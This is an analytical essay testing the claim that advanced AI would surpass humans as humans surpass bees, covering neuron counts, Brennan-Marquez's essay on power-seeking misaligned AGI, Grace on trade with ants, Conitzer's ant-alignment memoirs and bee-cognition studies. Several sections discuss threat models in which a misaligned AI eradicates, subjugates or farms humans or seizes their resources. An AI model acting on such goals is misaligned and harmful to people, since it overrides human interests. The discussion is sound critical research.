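# How Far Could AI Exceed Human Intelligence? The Comparison with Humans and Bees

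## What the comparison with bees claims

Writers on AI sometimes illustrate how far future systems might exceed people by comparing people with a simpler animal. In one version, advanced AI would be to humans as humans are to bees. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* imagines a far more capable AI dealing with the human race, and puts humans "in the 'bee' position". Other writers use snails, ants or owls, and their conclusions range from extinction to peaceful neglect.

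Written out, the comparison is a proportion. Let m stand for some measure of ability. The claim is then

m(AI) / m(human) = m(human) / m(bee).

If a person scores r times as high as a bee, the comparison claims that the AI scores r times as high as a person, and therefore r² times as high as a bee. Biologists can study both people and bees, but nobody has built the AI, so the comparison has to assume that the second ratio equals the first. This assumption makes sense only if a single measure applies to insects, people and machines, and if "times as much" is meaningful on that measure. There also has to be room above the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks there is plenty. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

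### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far more capable than humans across virtually all of them. Authors differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify as either.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, take the median person as their standard for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for these with the batteries that psychologists use on people, and score systems from 0 to 100 per cent. A system at 100 per cent counts as AGI, and the scale ends there, so it cannot express how far a later system exceeds a person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several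 such definitions and objects to them, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general. It favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described superintelligence as a machine that far surpasses any one person, however clever. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and finishes in a tenth of the time or less. It must do so in virtually every domain of human activity, which rules out AlphaGo because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A system that matched human experts at everything without outperforming them at anything would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

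Neither definition of superintelligence mentions an animal. A system could meet the DeepMind definition whether the gap in intelligence between it and people was smaller or much larger than the gap between people and bees.

### Four things the gap could mean

The gap may be in computing resources, meaning neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) in an animal, and chips and operations in a machine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Such a gap is easy to state and comparatively easy to widen, since a company can buy more chips, but it need not bring a matching gap in anything else. In *Bee-level intelligence*, a blog post written when the newest iPhone held 4.3 billion transistors, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire suspected that most computers already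 had far more computing power than a bee's brain. Yet he knew of no software that could do what a bee does: fly, avoid obstacles, find flowers, return and tell other bees where the flowers are.

A gap in tasks performed is a difference in what each party can do and how well. DeepMind's definition of ASI describes this kind of gap, which could be expressed as a ratio by counting how many people it would take to match the machine. The same method fails for humans and bees, because no number of bees can draft a lease. Performance also varies across tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. They use the term "jagged" for ability that is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

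Bostrom's idea of "quality superintelligence" concerns a gap in understanding. *Superintelligence 5*, an online summary of the relevant chapter of his book, describes it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. A bee can find the blossom in an orchard but cannot grasp that the orchard has an owner and a mortgage, even with more time or the help of more bees.

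The comparison can also concern power over the world. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, credited humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents a picture in which intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force". Brennan-Marquez's comparison with bees is also about power, since his point is that people could wipe bees out and have good reason not to. So is the better-known comparison with gorillas, whose survival depends on what people do.

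These gaps can differ enormously in size for the same pair of animals. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* cites the case of large mammals, whose brains can be a million times the size of an insect's, although their repertoire of behaviours is not much bigger. Saying only that AI will exceed us as we exceed bees therefore leaves open which gap is meant.

### Why a ranking does not give a ratio

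The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes a scenario in which AI exceeds "the intellectual potential of the human brain by many orders of magnitude". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase implies a number, but the passage doesn't give a unit for it.

Most people would rank a superintelligence above a human and a human above a bee. If we label the bee, the human and the AI 1, 2 and 3, the human scores twice as high as the bee, and the AI one and a half times as high as the human. The labels 1, 1,000 and 1,001 keep the same order but make the AI almost indistinguishable from the human. With 1, 10 and 10,000, the human exceeds the bee by a factor of ten, and the AI exceeds the human by a factor of a thousand. We can't choose between these sets of numbers from the ranking alone.

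Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a unit and a true zero, such as length or weight. Temperature in degrees Celsius has a unit but an arbitrary zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. IQ scores have neither. Testers set the average at 100 and score everyone else by comparison with other people, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and a bee has no score at all. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) grants that intelligence has no single unarguable measure, as distance and time do. His thesis can still hold without one because it is about who ranks first, but the comparison with bees needs more than a ranking because it is also about the size of the gap.

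Speed of adaptation would qualify as a measure, because a learner that needs five examples is ten times as quick as one that needs fifty. But the ratio exists only for tasks that both can learn, and tasks that a bee can never learn are a large part of what people have in mind when they compare humans with bees.

A more ambitious candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide to thinking about machine intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more:

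score of agent π = sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. A bee, a person and an AI each have a score in principle, but no general method exists for computing K, and Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally. The score also has a maximum, because performance on each task has one. If humans already scored a tenth of that maximum, no AI could score more than ten times as high as humans, whatever the ratio between humans and bees.

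### Counting neurons

The number of neurons in a brain has a unit and a true zero, and it is the easiest measure to look up. A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's about one million:

86,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 86,000.

Carried upward, the proportion calls for an AI equivalent to 86,000 human brains, or some 7.4 quadrillion neurons.

Both neuron counts are less precise than they look. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the human figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, whose data support an average of 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he could find, of five female brains, supports an average of 61 to 73 billion. For the honeybee, BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* gives about 960,000 and *Arthropod spatial cognition* about 810,000. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of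 brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, counted about 613,000 brain cells, according to the online post *The honeybee brain hosts over 600 000 neurons*, which quotes them. These figures put the ratio between about 64,000 and about 160,000. Lemire's synapse counts, 100 to 150 trillion in a person and about a billion in a bee, give a similar ratio of 100,000 to 150,000.

The counts are uncertain by a factor of two or three, but the bigger problem is that the number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5 per cent are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a human's.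 Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognitive ability. The elephant exceeds humans on that measure too, and the 2014 paper concludes that the cortex alone is a better guide. That may be right for mammals, but it can't be applied to bees, because insects have no cerebral cortex.

Neurons also differ in how much each one does. Wulfila Gronenberg, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona, says in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) that a small insect may have one or a few neurons for a function that uses thousands or tens of thousands in humans. The larger number allows greater precision. His most extreme example is the fairy wasp, which finds a host, mates, lays eggs, walks and flies with fewer than 10,000 neurons. Adam Shriver of Rethink Priorities,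 a research organisation that has compared the welfare of different species, adds that how much a brain can compute in a given time depends on the number of connections, the distance between neurons, signal speed and how long a neuron must wait before firing again. Some of these factors favour small brains. He points out that bees show abilities that scientists once thought required large brains.

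Much of any brain serves the body. Larger muscles need more motor neurons, and longer limbs need longer fibres. About 430,000 of the honeybee's 810,000 neurons are in the optic lobes, which process vision. Gronenberg suspects that ants have fewer neurons than bees mainly because they do not fly. An AI without muscles would not need an equivalent of the neurons that move them, so the whole-brain neuron count overstates what it has to match, though nobody knows by how much.

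Neuron counts carry some information. Godfrey and colleagues cite studies of vertebrates in which the number and density of brain cells seem to correlate with behaviour better than brain mass does, and among bees, brain size predicts learning. Such a loose correlation can support a rough ordering of species, but not the claim that a person is 86,000 times as able as a bee.

### The other animals

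In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems, might end in "machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking says we're going to get left in the dust* reproduces the answer. Read literally, the sentence compares differences, which makes it a much weaker claim than one about ratios. A human has just under 86 billion more neurons than a snail, so by neuron count a machine would need only about twice the human total to satisfy it. The African elephant, with 171 billion more neurons than a human, already does. If the sentence is read as a ratio, the machine would need millions of times the human total. Hawking also mentioned two much smaller steps, from ape-like ancestors to humans and from Einstein's parents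 to Einstein, and he did not explain why the snail was the right animal for the comparison with machines.

*Superintelligence* has a parable in which sparrows look for an owl chick to raise as their servant. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Katja Grace discussed why people do not trade with ants. Smith contrasts a pet rabbit with a tiger. People keep pets that are weaker than themselves, but he thinks that with AI we will be "sleeping next to a tiger".

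The implied gap varies greatly with the choice of animal. The table applies the neuron count to several species. The elephant figure comes from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, the ant figure is Gronenberg's estimate for a desert harvester ant, and the rest come from *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Human count (86 billion) divided by the animal's |
|---|---|---|
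| African elephant | 257 billion | 0.33 |
| Chimpanzee | 22 billion | 4 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 86,000 |
| Harvester ant | 90,000 | 960,000 |
| Snail | 10,000 | 8.6 million |

Replacing the chimpanzee with the snail changes AI's implied lead over humans by a factor of about two million. The measure is poor, but a writer who swaps one animal for another is still plainly making a different claim, and few writers defend the swap. They usually seem to choose the animal to suit the lesson, such as an owl because it eats sparrows or a tiger because it can kill its keeper. Brennan-Marquez is more open about this than most, and his reasons all concern how people treat the creature: bees pollinate, jellyfish are easier to avoid than to fight, and plankton go unnoticed. He thinks plankton may turn out to be the best analogy of the three. Many plankton are single-celled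 and have no neurons, so the ratio of neuron counts is undefined for them.

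## An essay that puts humans in the position of bees

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez disputes the premise that a misaligned AGI, one whose goals diverge from those of its makers, would probably use its power against humanity. He observes that people who warn about AI share this premise, though they give different odds of catastrophe. He thinks such an AGI would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

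The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists an essay of his called "Cooperation, Avoidance, and Indifference", dated 10 December 2022, which looks like the same piece under an earlier title. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that sponsored the contest, wanted new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it would pose. The essay is about the risk, with little on timing.

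Brennan-Marquez also posted a version on the funding site Manifund. It seems to be older than the Forum version, which discusses a January 2023 essay that the Manifund version does not cite. The Manifund version also makes several claims more boldly.

### The gap the essay assumes

Brennan-Marquez never estimates how far AGI will exceed people. He writes that AGI will have "vastly greater capability than humans" if the people he is answering are right. Elsewhere he credits AGI with an ability to form theories about the world that is equal to ours or vastly greater. Those are very different assumptions, and he gives no reasons for either. In the Manifund version, he stipulates the related claim that AGI's goals and capabilities will differ substantially from those of living things, which he finds plausible but is not sure is correct.

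This is a reasonable way to argue, because if catastrophe is unlikely even when the gap is vast, nobody has to settle how large the gap will be. But it also means the essay gives no evidence that AI will ever exceed human intelligence by as much as humans exceed bees. It only describes what might happen if AI did.

His examples differ in how much more powerful one side is than the other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone even though they would be easy prey. The leading hypothesis is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. These two species are fairly evenly matched. He then turns to humans and bees, where humans are vastly more powerful.

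### The parable of the bees

Bostrom's parable of the sparrows and the owl hints that things end badly for the sparrows, and Brennan-Marquez responds with a "parable of the bees". In 10,000 BC, a group of learned bees, the "Bee Intelligentsia", grows worried about *Homo sapiens*. They write the equivalent of academic papers warning that humans will soon reshape the environment and become "more powerful than we can imagine", and that humans may harm bees, on purpose or by accident, in pursuing their own goals. They recommend that bees start devoting a significant share of their collective energy to protecting themselves.

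He does not think the learned bees would be wrong, exactly, because human activity did put bees at some risk. Their mistake would be to give the risk too much weight, having overlooked what bees do for humans. The inference runs as follows:

1. Humans become vastly more powerful than bees and could wipe them out.
2. Bees pollinate plants, a service that humans would find hard to replace.
3. Humans therefore have a selfish reason to keep bees alive, and even to protect them from other threats.
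4. So a vast gap in power does not always end in the destruction of the weaker side.
5. AGI might likewise find humans worth keeping.

The fourth step is sound, since a single counterexample is enough to refute "always". In the fifth, Brennan-Marquez claims only that something might happen. He adds that AGI could keep people even if it had no current use for them, because they might prove useful later. An AGI that understood the world well would see many more possible uses for people than they can. He accepts that some of these arrangements would amount to farming humans, and compares them with the life of Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food.

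The history in the parable supports his argument less than it seems to. He writes that humans have a reason to protect bees "now that we understand pollination", but in 10,000 BC they did not understand it. Bees therefore survived for thousands of years before anyone protected them as pollinators, perhaps because people had no wish to exterminate them, or no means. Humans might not survive as long under an AGI that had great power but a poor understanding of what people are useful for.

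### From one case to a forecast

Brennan-Marquez argues that humans could survive AGI, and also that catastrophe makes up a small, perhaps negligible, share of the ways species with different goals have dealt with each other. He sees no reason to expect AGI to change that distribution. Greater capability would make it easier for AGI to eliminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. He imagines humans acquiring a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. He thinks that if divers could also use it on just the one jellyfish in front of them, they would probably do that and leave the rest of the species alone.

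In the Manifund version, Brennan-Marquez assumes that a power-seeking, misaligned AGI has emerged, divides the possibilities by how its goals relate to ours, and estimates the chance that each ends in catastrophe. The last column is the product of the two figures, using the upper end of his range of 2 to 3 per cent for unrelated goals.

| AGI's goals and human goals | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Product |
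|---|---|---|---|
| Converge | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflict directly | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Are unrelated | 70% | 3% | 2.1% |

The products add up to 8.35 per cent, and he gives the total as about 9 per cent. However, the sum he prints uses 50 per cent where his list has 25, and would come to nearly 15 per cent. After allowing for the chance that no such AGI emerges, he puts the overall risk at 1 to 3 per cent. He calls all this "intelligent guesswork", and in the Forum version he leaves the numbers out and says he hesitates to give any.

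Bees belong in the first row, so the parable illustrates a category of outcomes that its author gives a total probability of one in twenty. In the Manifund version, he writes that the default model should be humans and plankton, "not humans and bees". He thinks the widest gaps in capability produce the most complete indifference.

The 70 per cent figure is the one most open to question. He derives the weights from a rough count of species, and humans are indifferent to most species because most live in places where humans rarely go, such as the deep sea. He also says that conflict arises mainly between creatures that compete for resources in the same environment. AGI would start out in human buildings, running on electricity that people also want. If we swap the conflict and indifference weights and change nothing else, the total rises from about 8 per cent to about 18 per cent. We can't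 determine from the biology which set of weights is right for a machine.

His definition of catastrophe also keeps the figure low. He counts only the eradication or subjugation of a whole group, and says that humans killing a great many mosquitoes is nowhere near catastrophic "for mosquitos as a class". People who worry about AI would presumably call it a catastrophe if AI treated humans the way humans treat mosquitoes.

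The only commenter on the Forum post objected that nobody can calculate what a power-seeking AGI would do, and that speculating about a superior AI is like speculating about God. Brennan-Marquez did not reply. The objection points to a real difficulty for anyone who reasons from the bees' position. Conitzer's thought experiment with ants, discussed below, develops it much further.

### Why people do not trade with ants

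Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, broadly rejects a common retort to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with humanity instead of killing it. The retort is that we don't trade with ants, and it rests on the assumption that ants are so far below us that they have nothing to sell, and that we would simply take anything they did have. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls or move out of a kitchen before its owner poisoned them, and we could get almost none of this by force.

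She estimates that a million ants, each eating about 2 milligrams a day, would need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. The calculation is loose because she does not say how many ants were in the colony, but it is exact enough to show that both sides could gain.

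Grace argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may also lack the concepts and the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can communicate with us, so this obstacle would not apply to trade between them and us. She anticipates the reply that an AI's concepts might be as far beyond us as ours are beyond ants. She answers that useful bargains need very few concepts. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot with ants.

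If she is right, the size of an intelligence gap is a poor guide to whether two parties can deal with each other. In the Forum version of his essay, Brennan-Marquez takes up her argument and concludes that extra capability could make the greatest difference in cooperation, because a more capable party is better at spotting opportunities and explaining them.

Readers of Grace's essay raised several objections. One was that we can't communicate with ants because ants can't think. Their bodies could clean a cafeteria, but even with a perfect translator they couldn't plan the work or adapt it to what the customer wants. On this view, the gap in intelligence is the real obstacle to trade, and the failure to communicate is a symptom of it. Others pointed to animals that do understand us to some degree. Dogs follow instructions and grasp that a task earns a treat, yet people own them and breed them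 to be obedient, and when a dog stars in a film, its trainer receives the fee. Monkeys in Bali snatch tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, which resembles both trade and extortion. Dogs seem to me the harder case for Grace, because people can communicate with them and still mostly choose to command them.

Grace concedes that while ants can do many things that humans can't, AI will probably be able to do everything that humans do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants and people could talk to each other. But she argues that this need not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and that humans might remain useful in a number of niches for a while.

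### How long usefulness protects the weaker side

One reader suggested replacing the ants with bees. The ant comparison is supposed to show that a huge difference in intelligence makes the weaker side irrelevant or a nuisance to squash. The difference between bees and people is about as large, yet bees are far from irrelevant to human plans. The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine whether the weaker side matters. We have to look at how the relationship works in detail, and the reader doubted that analogies were the best way to do that.

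Another reader replied that beekeepers inseminate queens artificially, move hives around the country, take the honey and leave corn syrup in its place, and kill queens that are sick or uncooperative. The reader also quoted a report that the United States had lost 3.5 million of the 6 million honeybee colonies it had in 1947. Humans look after bees only as far as bees are useful to them. The pollination argument gives no reason to protect a colony that makes less money than the alternative, or a wild species that pollinates nothing people eat.

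People protect bees because bees are cheaper than any substitute. Whether an AI would keep humans for the same reason depends on whether keeping people alive and working would take fewer resources than getting the same work from machines. Several of Grace's readers expected it to take more, since a machine built for a task should need fewer resources than a person who does it. One of them pointed out that cars, planes and the internet replaced messengers on horseback.

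Brennan-Marquez's answer, that greater capability makes every option easier, works well enough when AGI is choosing between fighting people and avoiding them. It works less well for the pollination argument, because the more an AI exceeds us, the more likely it is to be able to build something that replaces us. The argument is therefore weakest when the gap is as vast as the essay grants. His examples of lasting human usefulness do not solve this problem. An AGI that wanted rare orchids might hire people to find them, or it might build robots. It might employ people to train those robots, which he compares to the way human workers already train their own replacements.

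Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to think that a weaker producer still has something to sell. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 drawings, while a person can write one report or make one drawing. In the time it takes to make a drawing, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. If the AI gives the person five reports for a drawing, both are better off, although the AI is far better at both tasks. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool that Seb Krier of DeepMind built to show this effect in an economy of humans and AIs, and notes that Krier acknowledges comparative advantage is not enough to ensure that humans flourish.

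The theorem also assumes that each side can choose to be left alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem shows only that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other. The stronger party might do better still by killing the other and taking its property. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of an AI that values cat videos and could make 500 of them with the energy a person uses to make one. Such an AI would gain more by taking the person's energy than by trading for the person's videos. Bees have no guarantee against seizure, and beekeepers take their honey without trading for it. People who already have such a guarantee could expect the AI to trade with them, but the prospect of trade would not give them one.

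### Ants that try to direct humans

Grace and Brennan-Marquez ask what the stronger party would want from the weaker. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer instead supposes that the stronger party is obedient, and asks whether the weaker one could give it sensible instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and describes the result in seven short memoirs by humans who serve them. "Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. He assumes that each kind of alignment is technically feasible, so any failure must come from what the ants asked for.

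In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They do these jobs well but never develop any science, so when a disease arrives they don't know how to respond, and colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms in order to kill them, and release them beside the colonies, where some eat many ants before they are killed. The ants could not have foreseen this outcome or understood an explanation of it afterwards, whereas most stories about badly specified goals involve a mistake that the people in charge could have foreseen.

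The next three memoirs each place a restriction on humans, and each restriction fails when a fungus infects the ants. In the first, humans may study the world but must act only in the old ways, so they identify the fungus but carry on building bridges. In the second, humans may tell the ants things but may not intervene. They can convey where food and predators are, but not the idea of infectious disease. Conitzer likens this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In the third, humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but are not allowed to make an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything an ant understands.

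In the sixth memoir, most of the restrictions are lifted and the ant hill is declared sacred. Humans fill planet after planet with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered hills, unaware that other planets exist. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light and watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because the ants would have to be different to understand the choice.

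The humans in these stories have concepts and options that the ants lack. They can do things that no ant could think of, so no ant could ask for or forbid them. This limits Grace's point about communication. The two species can communicate simple things, such as the locations of food and predators in the fourth memoir, but not the message that would have saved the colonies. "Go over there and we won't kill you" would work as a bargain even if the ants had no idea why the humans wanted them to move, though they could not judge whether it was a good one.

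One problem with the parable of the bees is that its bees have human concepts. Brennan-Marquez's learned bees write papers, weigh risks and could in principle have worked out how important pollination is to humans. Real bees could not have had this thought, which saves them in the story, because it requires the idea of a crop and of people who depend on it. If AGI were as far above us as we are above bees, we should expect to be just as poor at guessing what it might want from us. The essay's cheerful examples of orchids and coaching would then tell us very little, as would most frightening examples. The forecast makes more sense if the gap is smaller and humans can still follow what the AGI is doing.

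Conitzer acknowledges that he borrowed the size of the gap from others, who use ants to illustrate superintelligence, and writes that the analogy "suits my purposes". He leaves open whether such an AI is possible, but doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest system in mind, perhaps one that outdoes people in speed, scale or engineering but understands the world less well in some respects. He considers this more realistic than an AI that surpasses humans across the board but only by a little. The more modest system could still be deadly, for example by rapidly deploying an organism that killed everyone, even if it could not develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year.

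## Bees and image classifiers tested on the same kind of task

Brennan-Marquez and Conitzer both take the gap between people and insects as given. Biologists have spent decades testing what bees can learn, and in 2020 an intern at Open Philanthropy used their results to compare bees with a machine on roughly the same task. That study quantified a gap between an insect and an AI, which neither essay tries to do.

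### Faces, paintings and zero

In 2005, Adrian Dyer, Christa Neumeyer and Lars Chittka reported that honeybees can learn to tell human faces apart. They used black-and-white photographs from a standard test that people find moderately difficult. Bees found a drop of sugar water at the target face and bitter quinine at the other. When the two faces were similar, the bees started at chance, but after about a hundred choices each, they picked the target more than 80 per cent of the time in unrewarded tests. They also preferred the target to faces they had never seen, but did much worse when both photographs were upside down. These results come from five bees; two others failed an easier first stage, in which the wrong answer was a simple drawing of a face, and stopped coming back.

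Turning a picture upside down hurts people's recognition of faces more than of other things, which psychologists take as a sign that we process a face as a whole. Burke and Sulikowski (2013), in *The Evolution of Holistic Processing of Faces*, doubt that the bees processed faces this way. Each person appeared in only one photograph, so a bee could have relied on any feature that differed between the pictures, such as a shadow or the overall brightness. Inverting the picture would move that feature and lower the score, even if the bee had never recognised anybody. Martin Giurfa of the University of Toulouse reads the result similarly in *Bees recognize human faces using feature configuration* (2010). He thinks the bees saw the photographs as "strange flowers", since they got sugar for choosing them.

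Other experiments answer part of this criticism. In *Insect Brains Use Image Interpolation Mechanisms to Recognise Rotated Objects*, one group of bees learned each face from the front and turned by 60 degrees, then was tested on a new 30-degree view. *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* reports that the bees could recognise the new view, and that wasps have learned the photographs from the 2005 experiment about as well as honeybees did. So bees seem able to learn photographs of faces, but nobody has established that they see them as faces.

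Wu and colleagues reported in 2013 that honeybees can tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso after seeing only a few examples. Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, used displays of one to six elements to train some bees to choose the display with more elements and others to choose the one with fewer. They then offered the bees a choice between an empty display and one with elements. Bees that had learned to choose fewer went to the empty display, and bees that had learned to choose more avoided it, as Eklavya's *Bees Understand Zero* explains. The bees were more accurate when the other display had more elements. Yeager's *Bees Appear Able to Comprehend the Concept of Zero* quotes one of the researchers, Aurore Avarguès-Weber, who was surprised that the bees extended the rule to blank paper.

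Shaki and Fischer objected that the Howard team's tests were not demanding enough to show a grasp of number. The team replied that it had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for cues such as density and total area. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, then repeated the methods of one of Howard's studies with extra controls. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, the study found that bees could solve the tasks by spatial frequency, which is roughly how often light and dark alternate across a picture. A blank sheet has no alternation, so a bee that had learned to choose the plainer display would choose the blank one without any idea of zero.

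Very simple neural networks may be enough for such tasks. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* describes a model that scans the items in a display one at a time and keeps a running estimate of their number. With four artificial neurons, it reproduces how bees accept or reject displays after learning to choose two items rather than four. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* similarly applies two simple models, based on recordings from bees' brains, to visual patterns. If four neurons can do a task that sounds like arithmetic, a bee's success at it is weak evidence of how close bees are to people in intelligence. Describing the task in human terms makes the gap look smaller than it is.

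### Bumblebees and a foam ball

A study published in *Science* in June 2026 is harder to explain in this way. Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues in Finland adapted a century-old experiment in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, bumblebees first learned that a blue artificial flower held a reward. The researchers then moved the flower to the ceiling of a small chamber, which was too high for a standing bee to reach and too low for a bee to fly. To reach the flower, the bee had to roll a foam ball underneath it and climb onto the ball.

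Prisco says in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* that about 75 per cent of the bees that knew both the flower and the ball managed this. Bees that knew only the flower failed, as did bees that knew neither. But bumblebees like rolling balls, and Loukola grants in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that some could have solved this first test by chance while playing.

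His team therefore hid the flower behind barriers. In the hardest version, described in *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the bees had to move the ball into whichever of two compartments held the flower. They had seen the flower there earlier, but could not see it from where the ball started. NPR reports a success rate of about 80 per cent with the flower hidden. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 out of 22 bees (73 per cent) succeeded in a hidden-flower test, while Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives the same count for the study in general. If 16 out of 22 is the result for the two-compartment version, bees choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in forty.

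The task was less new to the bees than some of the publicity suggests. Bhambore says in the University of Oulu's statement that they "had never been trained to roll the ball". But in Prisco's account, the successful bees had earlier pushed a ball off a flower to get at the sugar, so they had been rewarded for moving a ball, though not for taking it to a particular place and climbing on it. A few bees instead hung from the ceiling to reach the flower, Bhambore told Scientific American. He next wants to test whether bees understand the physical properties of the objects they use. Other laboratories have had only four months to repeat the work.

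Loukola concludes that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability. His experiment supports only the narrower claim that about a million neurons are enough for this task. It wasn't designed to find tasks that people can do and bees can't, so it can't show that the human brain's 86 billion neurons add no further ability.

### Biological anchors and few-shot learning

A biological anchor is an estimate of how much computing an AI needs, based on estimates of how much an animal or human brain does. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used this approach in a draft report on when AI might become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She argued that a transformative model would need roughly as much computing to run as a human brain. Part of her evidence was that computer vision models were about as capable as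 bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing.

Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this claim about bees and posted the results on LessWrong under the username guicost. The study compares bees and image classifiers on few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new category or task from a handful of examples. In one image version, the learner sees two labelled pictures from each of three categories and must then sort new ones. By contrast, ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has thousands of pictures per category.

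Shor chose this task mainly for a practical reason, which is that researchers had already tested both bees and machines on this kind of task. Shor also had a theoretical reason, that an AI good at learning new tasks could learn whatever work would make it transformative.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the task, as Shor illustrates with arithmetic. A computer adds two six-digit numbers in one operation, while a person takes a couple of seconds, with the brain doing the equivalent of perhaps a quadrillion operations a second. People are therefore a few quadrillion times less efficient than a desktop computer at addition, but that ratio is no use for estimating how much computing a transformative AI would need.

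### The maze and the classifier

For the bees, Shor relied on an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture at the end of the first. It flew through a hole in the picture into the second chamber, where it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the back of the third chamber. Each had a tube at its centre, and the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice.

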